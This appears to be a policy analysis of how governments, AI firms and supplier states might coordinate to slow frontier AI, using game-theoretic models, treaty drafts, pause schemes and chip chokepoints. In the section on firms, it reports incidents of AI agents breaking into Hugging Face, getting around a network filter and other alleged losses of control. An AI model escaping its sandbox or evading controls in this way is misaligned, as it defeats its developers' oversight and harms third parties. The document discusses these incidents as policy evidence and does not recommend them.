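At APEC, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, as Interfax-Ukraine reported. Yet he then told a Fox News correspondent that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and he spoke at the White House of "joint guardrails". These statements are compatible if Trump objects to rules made by international bodies but accepts a few that he negotiates with Xi. He has also suggested that no other country comes close to the United States and China in AI, which would give them little reason to involve anyone else.

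Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and China has also rejected a slowdown. China's position is hard to explain on Aarne and Petrie's figures, by which a country that is behind, with a 20 per cent chance of winning the race, would get nearly four times as much from a treaty as from racing. But China may think its chances are much better than that, or expect that a treaty written now would lock in the American lead. It may also not regard losing the race as the disaster that Aarne and Petrie assume it to be.

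Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report, quotes Bessent as saying that the military understanding had nothing to do with this competition. If the United States completely cut off China's access to both smuggled chips and those rented abroad, and China found no substitute, China would have about 40 per cent less advanced compute than forecast. The Institute for Progress expected smuggling to supply 7 per cent of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, in addition to the large share rented abroad.

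If the restrictions worked, they would make China less necessary to an agreement, because American developers could slow down for longer before anyone caught up. But they would also make an agreement less attractive to the United States. With Aarne and Petrie's suggested values, increasing the American chance of winning from 70 to 80 per cent raises the value of racing from about 0.95 to 1.08, which is more than the treaty's value of 1.

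Beijing has reacted patiently so far. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, saying the chip rules violated the two leaders' understandings, but on 24 November it extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for chips and military equipment. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* interprets the extension as a sign that China is keeping the trade truce alive while it waits to see how strictly Washington enforces the rules.

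The AI talks depend on that truce more than their subject would suggest. Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) quotes a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman as saying that the first dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations. This makes it easier to trade a concession on AI for one on tariffs or chips. The European Union made a similar trade across issues when it eased Russia's way into the World Trade Organization. Holding the AI talks within trade consultations also means that a dispute over minerals could interrupt talks about runaway AI agents.

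The two governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), but no outcome was publicly known by 2 December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*. Relations were already souring. Washington warned American companies about the risks of doing business in China, and the Chinese commerce ministry called the warning a smear, according to City News Service's *Daily Buzz* (2026).

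George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) that the United States and China might build trust by starting with something easy, such as farm trade. On AI, Abiri proposes that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Such requirements would go further than a hotline because they could delay a product, but each government could enforce them on its own companies without inspecting the other's.

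### A treaty founded by the two powers

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a much stricter draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is an American non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like today's methods. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops AI from becoming more capable until it is safe to continue.

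The draft prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires monitoring of those above 10²². Outside estimates put GPT-4's training run at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the limit is roughly a twentieth of what developers were already using in 2023. Owners would have to register any chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and keep it where inspectors could monitor it.

At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so somebody who hid a cluster just below the registration limit could not train a forbidden model in any reasonable time. But if training became three times as efficient each year, then after two years the same cluster could train a model as good as today's 10²⁴-operation model in well under two years. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make training more efficient.

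Other countries would join partly for the benefits and partly under pressure. Members would keep access to AI chips and existing AI applications. Outsiders would lose their chip supply and could face sanctions. If nothing else worked, members could act to disable a dangerous project. The United States and China would thus be necessary as founders. They would then try to get other countries to join, and use their control of inputs against those that still refused.

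Scher and colleagues think their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but concede that the political will doesn't exist, which is the main objection to the proposal. The United States and China, as its two founders, would have to be convinced that superintelligence is more dangerous than losing to each other, and neither government's public statements suggest that it believes this. If both did, much of the bargaining problem would already be solved.

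Enforcement is the other weak point. Inspectors can count chips, but a few people can do banned research in private. A threat to disable a project is much less believable against Russia or another nuclear-armed state than against a small country. Because the founders supply most of the enforcement, the treaty might not survive if either left.

### Could threats of sabotage replace a treaty?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals could restrain each other without signing anything. If one state tried to gain a dominant lead in AI, others would see it as a threat to their survival and sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert interference, then escalate to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, to strikes on data centres. Expecting this response, no state would try to gain such a lead. The three call this "mutual assured AI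 malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe the leading AI powers are already in this situation.

Sabotage is one way of changing the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example, joint restraint gave each state 4 and racing alone gave 5. Suppose a successful act of sabotage leaves the racer with 1, and let s be the chance that it succeeds. Racing alone then brings

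5(1 − s) + s = 5 − 4s,

which is less than 4 if s is above one quarter. Fairly unreliable sabotage would be enough. But if racing alone were worth 20, s would have to be above 84 per cent. Deterrence is weakest where Hendrycks and colleagues need it most, since they are concerned with a prize that could give one state dominance over the others.

The threat also has to be believable. Cyberattacks might delay a project by only a few weeks, and developers could spread the work over many sites or hide it. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would do more damage but could start a war. The racing state may reasonably doubt that its rival would take that risk to stop a project that might not succeed.

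There is also no obvious moment to strike, because AI progress is gradual, unlike a nuclear launch, and the same data centre can run a chatbot or train its successor. If each of the two powers had a 5 per cent chance every year of attacking because it mistook ordinary development for a bid for dominance, the chance of at least one such attack within ten years would be about 64 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest making the steps of escalation clear, building data centres away from cities and allowing some inspection. These measures would reduce the danger, but two states that could agree on all of them would be part of the way to a treaty.

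Even if the scheme worked, it wouldn't leave the decision to the United States and China alone. A state with little compute but skilled hackers could sabotage a frontier project, so Russia might be able to block a bid for dominance that it had no chance of making itself. It could also sabotage a project that the United States and China had agreed to run together.

### Is each government a single actor?

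An agreement with the United States may have to satisfy several players, whereas most game-theoretic models treat a state as one player with stable preferences. A treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators who vote, so a little over a third can block it. The Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999, three years after President Clinton signed it. A president can make a less formal agreement alone, but the next president can abandon it, as happened twice with the Paris climate agreement.

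Suppose each new president has an 80 per cent chance of keeping an AI agreement. China could then be 80 per cent sure that the United States would still comply after one change of president, but only 64 per cent sure after two. In the two-state assurance game, restraint was the better choice only if a state was more than two thirds sure that its rival would also show restraint. So China could accept a commitment that had to survive one change of president, but not two.

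Congress is also divided. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, which goes much further than anything Trump has discussed with Xi. Senator Mark Kelly has introduced two bills to preserve human judgement in military AI, but neither has passed. The Republican defeat in the midterm elections strengthened those who want tighter restrictions on China. Members of Congress may therefore press for both more caution about AI and more rivalry with China.

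US departments also disagree. Bessent's Treasury leads the AI dialogue, while the Commerce Department writes the chip rules. HK01, the Hong Kong outlet that published 張's *APEC｜貝森特：中美元首達共識 凡涉AI技術軍事決策須有人類參與*, also reported Bessent's complaint that rules were ready and Commerce had not acted on them. Bessent has since played down the dispute and said that everyone follows Trump's instructions. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese commerce ministry, said that Beijing recognises that American agencies have "different practices" and is giving Washington time to decide what it wants. This tolerance helps keep the talks going, but it also suggests that China doesn't assume one department's promise commits the others.

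China has fewer public disputes of this kind and no presidential election. Observers widely expect Xi to win another term at a Communist Party congress in 2027, so he could probably keep a promise for longer than Trump can. But Xi still has to work to keep control. On 24 November, China announced an investigation of a member of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, who is the fourth to be investigated in the current term. The congress gives Xi a reason to keep relations with Washington stable, but that reason may weaken once the congress is over.

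The Chinese side of the AI dialogue also doesn't cover the whole subject. He Lifeng, who leads it, is responsible for trade talks, whereas the understanding on human control would have to bind the armed forces. Xi commands them as chairman of the Central Military Commission and could order them to comply, but foreign governments would find it hard to tell whether the forces had complied.

In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump's term ends in January 2029.

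## Can a handful of AI firms decide the outcome?

Governments would sign a treaty on frontier AI, but companies do most of the work it would restrict. These companies could restrain themselves and hope their rivals follow. They could also change what their governments will accept, or deny inspectors the access needed to check compliance.

### Does one firm's restraint change another's conduct?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and one Chinese developer, Zhipu AI.

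Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published such policies, in that order, in the eight months before the summit. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs, or a draft, around the deadline of February 2025. Developers therefore copied one another, at least in publishing policies, but each company chose its own thresholds and nobody could enforce them.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, so the policy offers the least protection when the race is close. The condition fits the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a bigger lead allows the leader to be more careful.

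In August, OpenAI announced that it had suspended part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In September, it suspended training of its most capable models after another agent got around a network filter. It also decided not to release GPT-6 Astra's successor, which had done worse in safety tests, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

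These pauses involved sacrifice, but they weren't offers to cooperate with rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in had forced the company to pause. A competitor that watched OpenAI repair its safeguards learned little about whether OpenAI would hold back afterward.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more direct appeal on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Of these steps, Anthropic committed itself only to letting in outside evaluators.

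Altman replied the same day that independent evaluators were a great idea and "we will do the same" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Nine weeks later, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

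OpenAI's conduct did change after Anthropic's pledge, though by less than Altman's statement implied. It's harder to say how much of the change Anthropic caused. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under a White House accord, and California had just sued the company over 80 alleged incidents of lost control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic's pledge may have helped shape the accord, but OpenAI might also have let evaluators in because of the lawsuit and the Hugging Face incident.

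Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) criticized Amodei's plan on the grounds that letting evaluators in doesn't slow a company down. Under the plan, any actual slowdown always depended on others.

Anthropic partly answered the criticism on 30 November, when it said it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei called the delay substantial because leading American developers are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, a six-week delay would cut its lead by nearly half.

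For 14 days, Anthropic also bars any new model that advances the frontier from helping to develop later models, except in safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The difference suggests roughly how much longer Anthropic would wait if its rivals had to wait too.

It is too early to know whether anyone will follow the November delay, but responses to Amodei's September essay were mixed. Elon Musk, whose company develops Grok, wrote that "Dario is right". He later said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would reduce misuse by customers but not the danger from systems inside the laboratory.

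Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It had probably done much of the training before Amodei's essay appeared, so the releases are weak evidence of its current pace. But they show that Google wasn't holding back finished models.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. His position makes sense if each company would bear most of the damage from its own mistakes, but not if a catastrophe would harm everyone.

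Amodei's plan for companies to coordinate covers only those in democratic countries, so Chinese developers would stay outside it until governments reached an agreement. An American slowdown would give Chinese developers less to copy but wouldn't commit them to anything.

### Who decides what inspectors can see?

Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic later became more flexible. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public.

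Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

These terms would let evaluators report many kinds of bad practice, but they might not be enough to verify a cap on development. An inspector who can't see a model's architecture may struggle to judge whether a company has found a more efficient way to train it. The companies also choose their own evaluators. The Chinese government would have little reason to trust an American organisation that Anthropic selected, and Anthropic would be even less willing to give its secrets to an inspector chosen by Beijing.

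While inspections are voluntary, any developer can prevent verification of its own work, so an agreement that has to cover all leading developers needs each one's cooperation. A government can change that by making inspections compulsory. A company could still delay inspectors in court or mislead them, though it would risk penalties.

### Can firms change what governments will accept?

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wanted the means to slow development if it became necessary, not an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists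 of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI as a company endorsed the aim and said that the world may need to slow AI's advance at some point (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). This weakened one argument against regulation, that the people who understand the technology best see no need for it.

Two months later, the US and China agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel, both compatible with the letter's requests. But the Hugging Face break-in had given the two governments a separate reason to talk, so the letter may have made no difference.

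On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal safety controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary, has no legal force and sets no limit on how fast a company may develop AI.

The accord may have made it harder for OpenAI to avoid outside assessors, but it is mixed evidence of the companies' political influence. They helped turn some of their safety proposals into a common promise, but that promise did not include what Amodei most wanted from other developers, a limit on their pace.

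In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation instead. Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments and tests, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and measures to control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. Under his proposal, regulators could block a model's release, its use inside the company or even its training. He still rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

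Congress might be more receptive after the midterm elections. *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says some lawmakers are discussing a Senate committee to coordinate AI policy, but Trump still opposes broad restrictions. If a law passes, the voters who changed the majority may have mattered more than the companies that asked for it.

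Companies may have more power to prevent a law than to secure one. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety precautions from frontier developers. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law based mainly on disclosure, which Anthropic had endorsed. These cases suggest that proposals pass more easily when developers disagree among themselves or can accept the result. They don't prove that the companies decided either outcome, since Newsom gave other reasons for the veto.

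### "We will if they will"

Developers are reluctant to slow down alone, so several have said, as Demis Hassabis did, that they might do so together. The wording of such a promise matters, because two companies that each promise to pause if the other pauses would keep their promises whether both paused or neither did.

To avoid this, each company could make its pause conditional on the others' promises instead of their pauses. Each could commit to pause on 1 March if all the others had signed the same commitment by 1 February. A company that signed would risk nothing if a rival refused, as under a treaty with an entry threshold. Once all had signed, each would know that the others were committed to pausing and when they had to do so.

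In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that if testing found sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model, its developer would pause certain work and other developers would be told to pause related work. They would resume only after taking adequate precautions. This gives competitors a reason to stop together, but it might also discourage a developer from looking too hard for dangerous capabilities in its own model.

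In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had, for example, a better replacement for the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Altman endorsed the idea. By the next day, no other developer had publicly replied, according to Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026).

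On OpenAI's main test, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the average probability (geometric mean) that the model gives to the correct next piece of text has risen from 37 to 40 and then to more than 45 per cent. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) explains that the test text comes from OpenAI's internal code, so other developers can't directly compare their scores with these. Step-by-step reasoning makes models more capable without lowering perplexity, so a developer could stay within a perplexity limit and still build a more dangerous system.

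Even with a good measure, false alarms could end a conditional agreement. Suppose five developers pause, and each month an inspector has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that any one of them has resumed. If a single alarm frees everyone to resume, the pause has only about a 21 per cent chance of lasting six months, even if nobody cheats. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, that chance is 74 per cent. Developers could reduce the problem by investigating an alarm before anyone resumes, but this would give a cheat more time to work while the others are still paused.

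New entrants can also undermine an agreement to pause. If the agreement names five companies, a sixth can catch up while they wait. If it instead depends on every company near the frontier, any newcomer that refuses to join can end the pause for everybody. A company with little interest in safety could therefore become decisive just by getting close enough to the leaders.

Antitrust law is another obstacle, at least in the United States. Competitors generally may not agree to restrict what they produce, and an agreement to delay better models could look like a cartel. A safety motive doesn't necessarily make such an agreement legal. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

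Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Infobae describes that support as an antitrust exemption. Even a slowdown involving only private companies may therefore need the American government's support.

Technical standards are easier to defend under antitrust law than agreements to limit development. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* reports that Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Google and Microsoft on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. A company is also free to slow down on its own. American courts generally protect the right of competitors to lobby together for a law, so developers can ask Congress to impose a common limit on the pace of development that they might not be allowed to agree on among themselves.

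### How large should the fine be?

A voluntary agreement needs penalties large enough to stop members from cheating, but developers may refuse to join if they fear being punished by mistake. A simple model from 2026 illustrates this conflict. With its figures multiplied by 100, a developer gains 48 from membership and loses 20 by complying. A member that cheats avoids that loss and gains another 35, but loses 10 by hiding the violation. A developer that stays outside gets zero.

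The cheat is therefore better off by 35 + 20 − 10 = 45 before any fine. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat half the time and wrongly punish an honest member 6 per cent of the time. Cheating then raises the chance of a fine, F, by 44 percentage points, so honesty pays if

0.44F > 45, or F > 102.

An honest member gains 28 before fines and expects to lose 0.06F to mistaken ones. Joining is therefore worthwhile only if

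28 > 0.06F, or F < 467.

Any fine between 102 and 467 makes developers both join and comply, but under different assumptions there can easily be no fine that does both. In this model, membership is worth more when the agreement covers a larger share of frontier capacity. The example assumes 60 per cent. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Fine must be above | Fine must be below |
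|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 467 |
| Inspectors catch only 15% of cheats | 500 | 467 |
| The agreement covers only 31% of capacity | 102 | 80 |
| Outsiders enjoy half the benefits of membership | 102 | 67 |
| Cheating brings in 1,000 instead of 35 | 2,295 | 467 |

No fine works if any one of these changes is made. The five leading developers would provide 31 per cent coverage if capacity were measured by their share of the world's compute. The case in which outsiders share the benefits is also realistic, because safety is a public good. A developer that hoped to win a race to AGI could value cheating at far more than any ordinary fine.

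More accurate inspections are better than larger fines because they deter cheats without frightening off honest members. If inspectors caught 90 per cent of cheats, a fine of 54 would be enough. Governments can also remove the upper limit on fines by making the rules compulsory, since a developer would then have to leave the country to avoid them. An international agreement cannot be made compulsory for a state that refuses to sign it.

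### Could laboratories pay for safety by cooperating?

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, tries to attract members by offering laboratories a commercial benefit. An independent matchmaker would pair laboratories that could gain by sharing compute, data or research results. Each pair would pay a fee to fund AI safety research. The laboratories would not have to promise to slow down.

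Suppose two laboratories would gain 20 between them by sharing. Finding what to share, writing the contract and checking compliance themselves would cost them 25, so they wouldn't share. If a matchmaker does this work for a total fee of 8, each laboratory comes out 6 ahead.

Once the pair have met, they might make their next deal privately and save 4 each. If the matchmaker found out, it would exclude them from later deals, and each would lose 6 per deal. With one deal per period and certain detection, the threat of exclusion is enough to deter them if they value the next period at more than 40 per cent of the present one. Kapelko argues that the small number of frontier laboratories helps, because they expect to deal with one another again. But Abraham and colleagues point out that this expectation weakens if one of them may soon reach AGI and end the game.

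Sharing also speeds up AI progress, so the safety research has to make up for the extra danger. Kapelko aims to close Tan's "suicide region", the range of values of AGI in which developers deploy it at an expected loss. In the earlier example, raising the chance of safety from 50 to 80 per cent would shrink the region from 2–22 to 1.25–6.25.

Closing the region completely would take much more. If the second developer to deploy received 10 per cent of the value of AGI, the chance of safety would have to reach about 99.4 per cent. If the winner took everything, safety would have to be certain. Kapelko proves that the fund can close the region in finite time when the second developer gets some share of the value, but a leading developer might deploy before then.

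The fee could also deter laboratories from making a deal. Kapelko sets it equal to the expected damage from the faster progress that a deal causes. In the model, this damage grows in proportion to the benefit of sharing, so a more productive deal is no better able to cover its fee. Whether it can depends on how large the catastrophe would be compared with the laboratories' value. If that value grows by 30 per cent a year and five years of safety research gives a 63 per cent chance of a safe system, the fee exceeds the gain when a catastrophe would cost more than about twice the two laboratories' combined value. The matchmaker would then have to charge less than the expected damage to attract any customers.

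Some safety research also makes AI more capable. Kapelko shows that if too much of the fund goes to such work, arranging more deals can't make the scheme work. In a version of the analysis that includes the gradual build-up of safety knowledge, any leakage into capabilities makes a very large number of deals counterproductive. The matchmaker would need to know in advance which research was safe to fund, but Kapelko concedes that there is no agreed way to tell.

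The scheme would also do little to connect American and Chinese projects, since export controls and other restrictions hinder sharing between them. It could at most ease competition within one country, and might speed up that country's AI development.

### Would an agreement protect the companies that wrote it?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objected that Amodei's plan would let established companies write the rules and keep newcomers out of the market. They can afford large legal teams, while a new competitor may not be able to. According to Freedom Bunker, he also complained that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would have the power to stop a company's work.

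The cost argument is reasonable. Compliance costs of $20 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, but 20 per cent at one that earns $100 million. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly said regulation should place fewer burdens on smaller companies away from the frontier. Lighter rules for these companies protect start-ups at first, but not those that grow enough to challenge the leaders.

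Rules also differ in how they affect competition. A licence that only a few companies can obtain protects their position. A cap on the most capable models holds back the leaders more, because everyone else can keep improving until they reach it. A joint slowdown might still be profitable for the leaders, since each could spend less on the race without losing ground to the others. Antitrust officials should therefore be suspicious even when the companies sincerely care about safety.

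According to Willison, Anthropic did not sign a July letter in favour of open models, and Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Restrictions on copying models might keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, but they would also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors.

Other parts of Amodei's proposal are harder to explain as self-protection. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and says that complying with a federal law shouldn't shield a company from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted friendly regulation would probably ask for the opposite on both points.

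thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries more that the rules would be too weak to restrain the established companies. It would be hard to write a requirement for risk reports that Meta or xAI, or even Anthropic, couldn't satisfy on paper without becoming safer. In that case, large companies could treat compliance as routine paperwork, and small ones would bear the cost without the public gaining much protection.

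Le Pogam's concern about regulators applies to any authority that can halt a company's work. Courts could review the authority's decisions, and evaluators who can publish unfavourable findings would make it harder for regulators or companies to hide mistakes. Rules that apply automatically above a published threshold would give officials less room to favour anyone, but would be easier for developers to work around.

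## Can other states change the outcome?

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, so they have to influence AI development indirectly. A few host companies that make machines or materials the developers need. Others have customers the developers want, or could draft rules that the leading AI states might accept later.

### Who could cut off the supply of chips?

Companies in several countries help make advanced AI chips. Nvidia and other American firms design most of these chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. TSMC prints the circuits with machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which only ASML in the Netherlands sells. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. Japanese firms supply most of the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the printed pattern.

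| Country | What it could withhold | When developers would notice | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Finished chips | Within weeks | Samsung and Intel, on a much smaller scale |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Once stocks ran out, in weeks or months | The American firm Micron, for part of the demand |
| Japan | Photoresist and other materials | After several months | A few smaller suppliers |
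| Netherlands | Spare parts and repairs for EUV machines | Within months | Hardly any |
| Netherlands | New EUV machines | After a year or more | None on the market |

The delays are rough estimates, but they generally grow with distance from the finished product. A silicon wafer spends three months or more in the factory, so chips would keep coming out for a while after deliveries of photoresist stopped. EUV machines run for many years, so refusing to sell new ones would delay new factories without stopping existing ones.

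Developers would also keep the chips they had before an embargo. If a developer had planned to match the 3.3-fold annual growth in the world's AI compute but received no new chips, it would have 55 per cent of its planned compute after six months, 30 per cent after a year and 9 per cent after two years. It could still improve its algorithms, so an embargo would slow frontier development considerably but not halt it.

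So far, these countries have mostly used their power to support the United States. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, didn't license the sale. TSMC stopped taking orders from Huawei in 2020, after Washington extended its export rules to foreign chips made with American technology. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the Netherlands joined the American-led supply-chain group Pax Silica in June 2026, and that Taiwan endorsed its principles in a separate statement.

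Using the same power against the United States would be much harder. ASML makes its EUV light sources in San Diego, and chip designers everywhere rely on American software. Taiwan needs American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion, while Japan and South Korea host American troops. North American customers also provide roughly three quarters of TSMC's revenue.

Suppose an American slowdown is worth 40 to a supplier country, and an embargo would bring it losses of 30 from missed sales and American retaliation. The embargo makes sense only if it has more than a 75 per cent chance of working. If the country would also lose the American security guarantee, bringing its total losses to 200, the embargo would not make sense even if it were certain to work. American officials can make the same calculation, so they would probably not believe the threat of an embargo.

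An embargo would also hurt the United States more than China. American developers buy most of TSMC's AI chips, whereas export controls have already pushed China to make its own with older lithography machines. If American compute stopped growing and China's kept growing 3.3-fold a year from a sixteenth of the American level, China would catch up in about 28 months. China probably couldn't expand that fast, since many of the chips it smuggles or rents come from the same factories. But the possibility would give Washington another reason to resist, and the suppliers have less leverage over China.

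Using a chokepoint can also weaken it. In 2019, Japan restricted exports of photoresist and two other chipmaking chemicals to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour. Korean factories kept running, partly because Japan continued to license shipments. Korean companies looked for other suppliers and developed their own materials. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. An EUV machine is far harder to replace than a chemical, but Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype, which had not yet produced working chips.

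These countries could therefore do more to enforce an agreement that Washington had accepted than to make Washington accept one. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing could prevent superintelligence even if some countries never joined. That may be right if the United States is a member. A coalition without the United States would have the factories but lack most of the chip designers and cloud companies.

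### How far does Europe's market power reach?

The European Union's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about half the estimated number used to train GPT-4. The developer then has to test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

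If a developer earned $50 billion worldwide and 15 per cent of that in the EU, the largest fine under the EU's AI Act would be $1.5 billion, and leaving the EU would cost it $7.5 billion in sales. It would therefore accept tests that cost a few hundred million dollars. It would probably leave rather than accept a slowdown that made it lose the lead in a race for AGI. The Act doesn't require such a slowdown, and it largely exempts military systems and research on models that haven't reached the market.

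European rules can spread because companies find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the "Brussels Effect". It works best for products that companies can't easily adapt to each market. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so a safety test done for Europe also benefits customers elsewhere. But a developer can label AI-generated content only in Europe, or release a model there a few months late.

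The Brussels Effect can also work through governments that copy European law. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, finds that this hasn't yet happened with AI. Many governments that might have followed the EU have instead avoided strict regulation or sought deals with Washington or Beijing. The EU has also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months.

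*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that almost all twenty jurisdictions, which include the EU, deal with the same four functions in similar terms, but that they differ in which models their rules cover. Only the EU and South Korea define those models by a property of the model itself and add a numerical threshold, while fifteen others use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. So these governments have not converged on a rule that developers could meet once for all of them.

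### Certifying countries instead of companies

A group of countries could have more market power than the EU alone. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum safety standards and check whether each country's laws and regulators enforce them. It would certify countries, not companies. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export specialised chips to those countries.

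The standards might require a licence for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, and for any data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips. National regulators would deal with the companies, which should reduce fears that foreign inspectors would steal trade secrets. The organisation could do the technical monitoring for poorer countries that asked for it.

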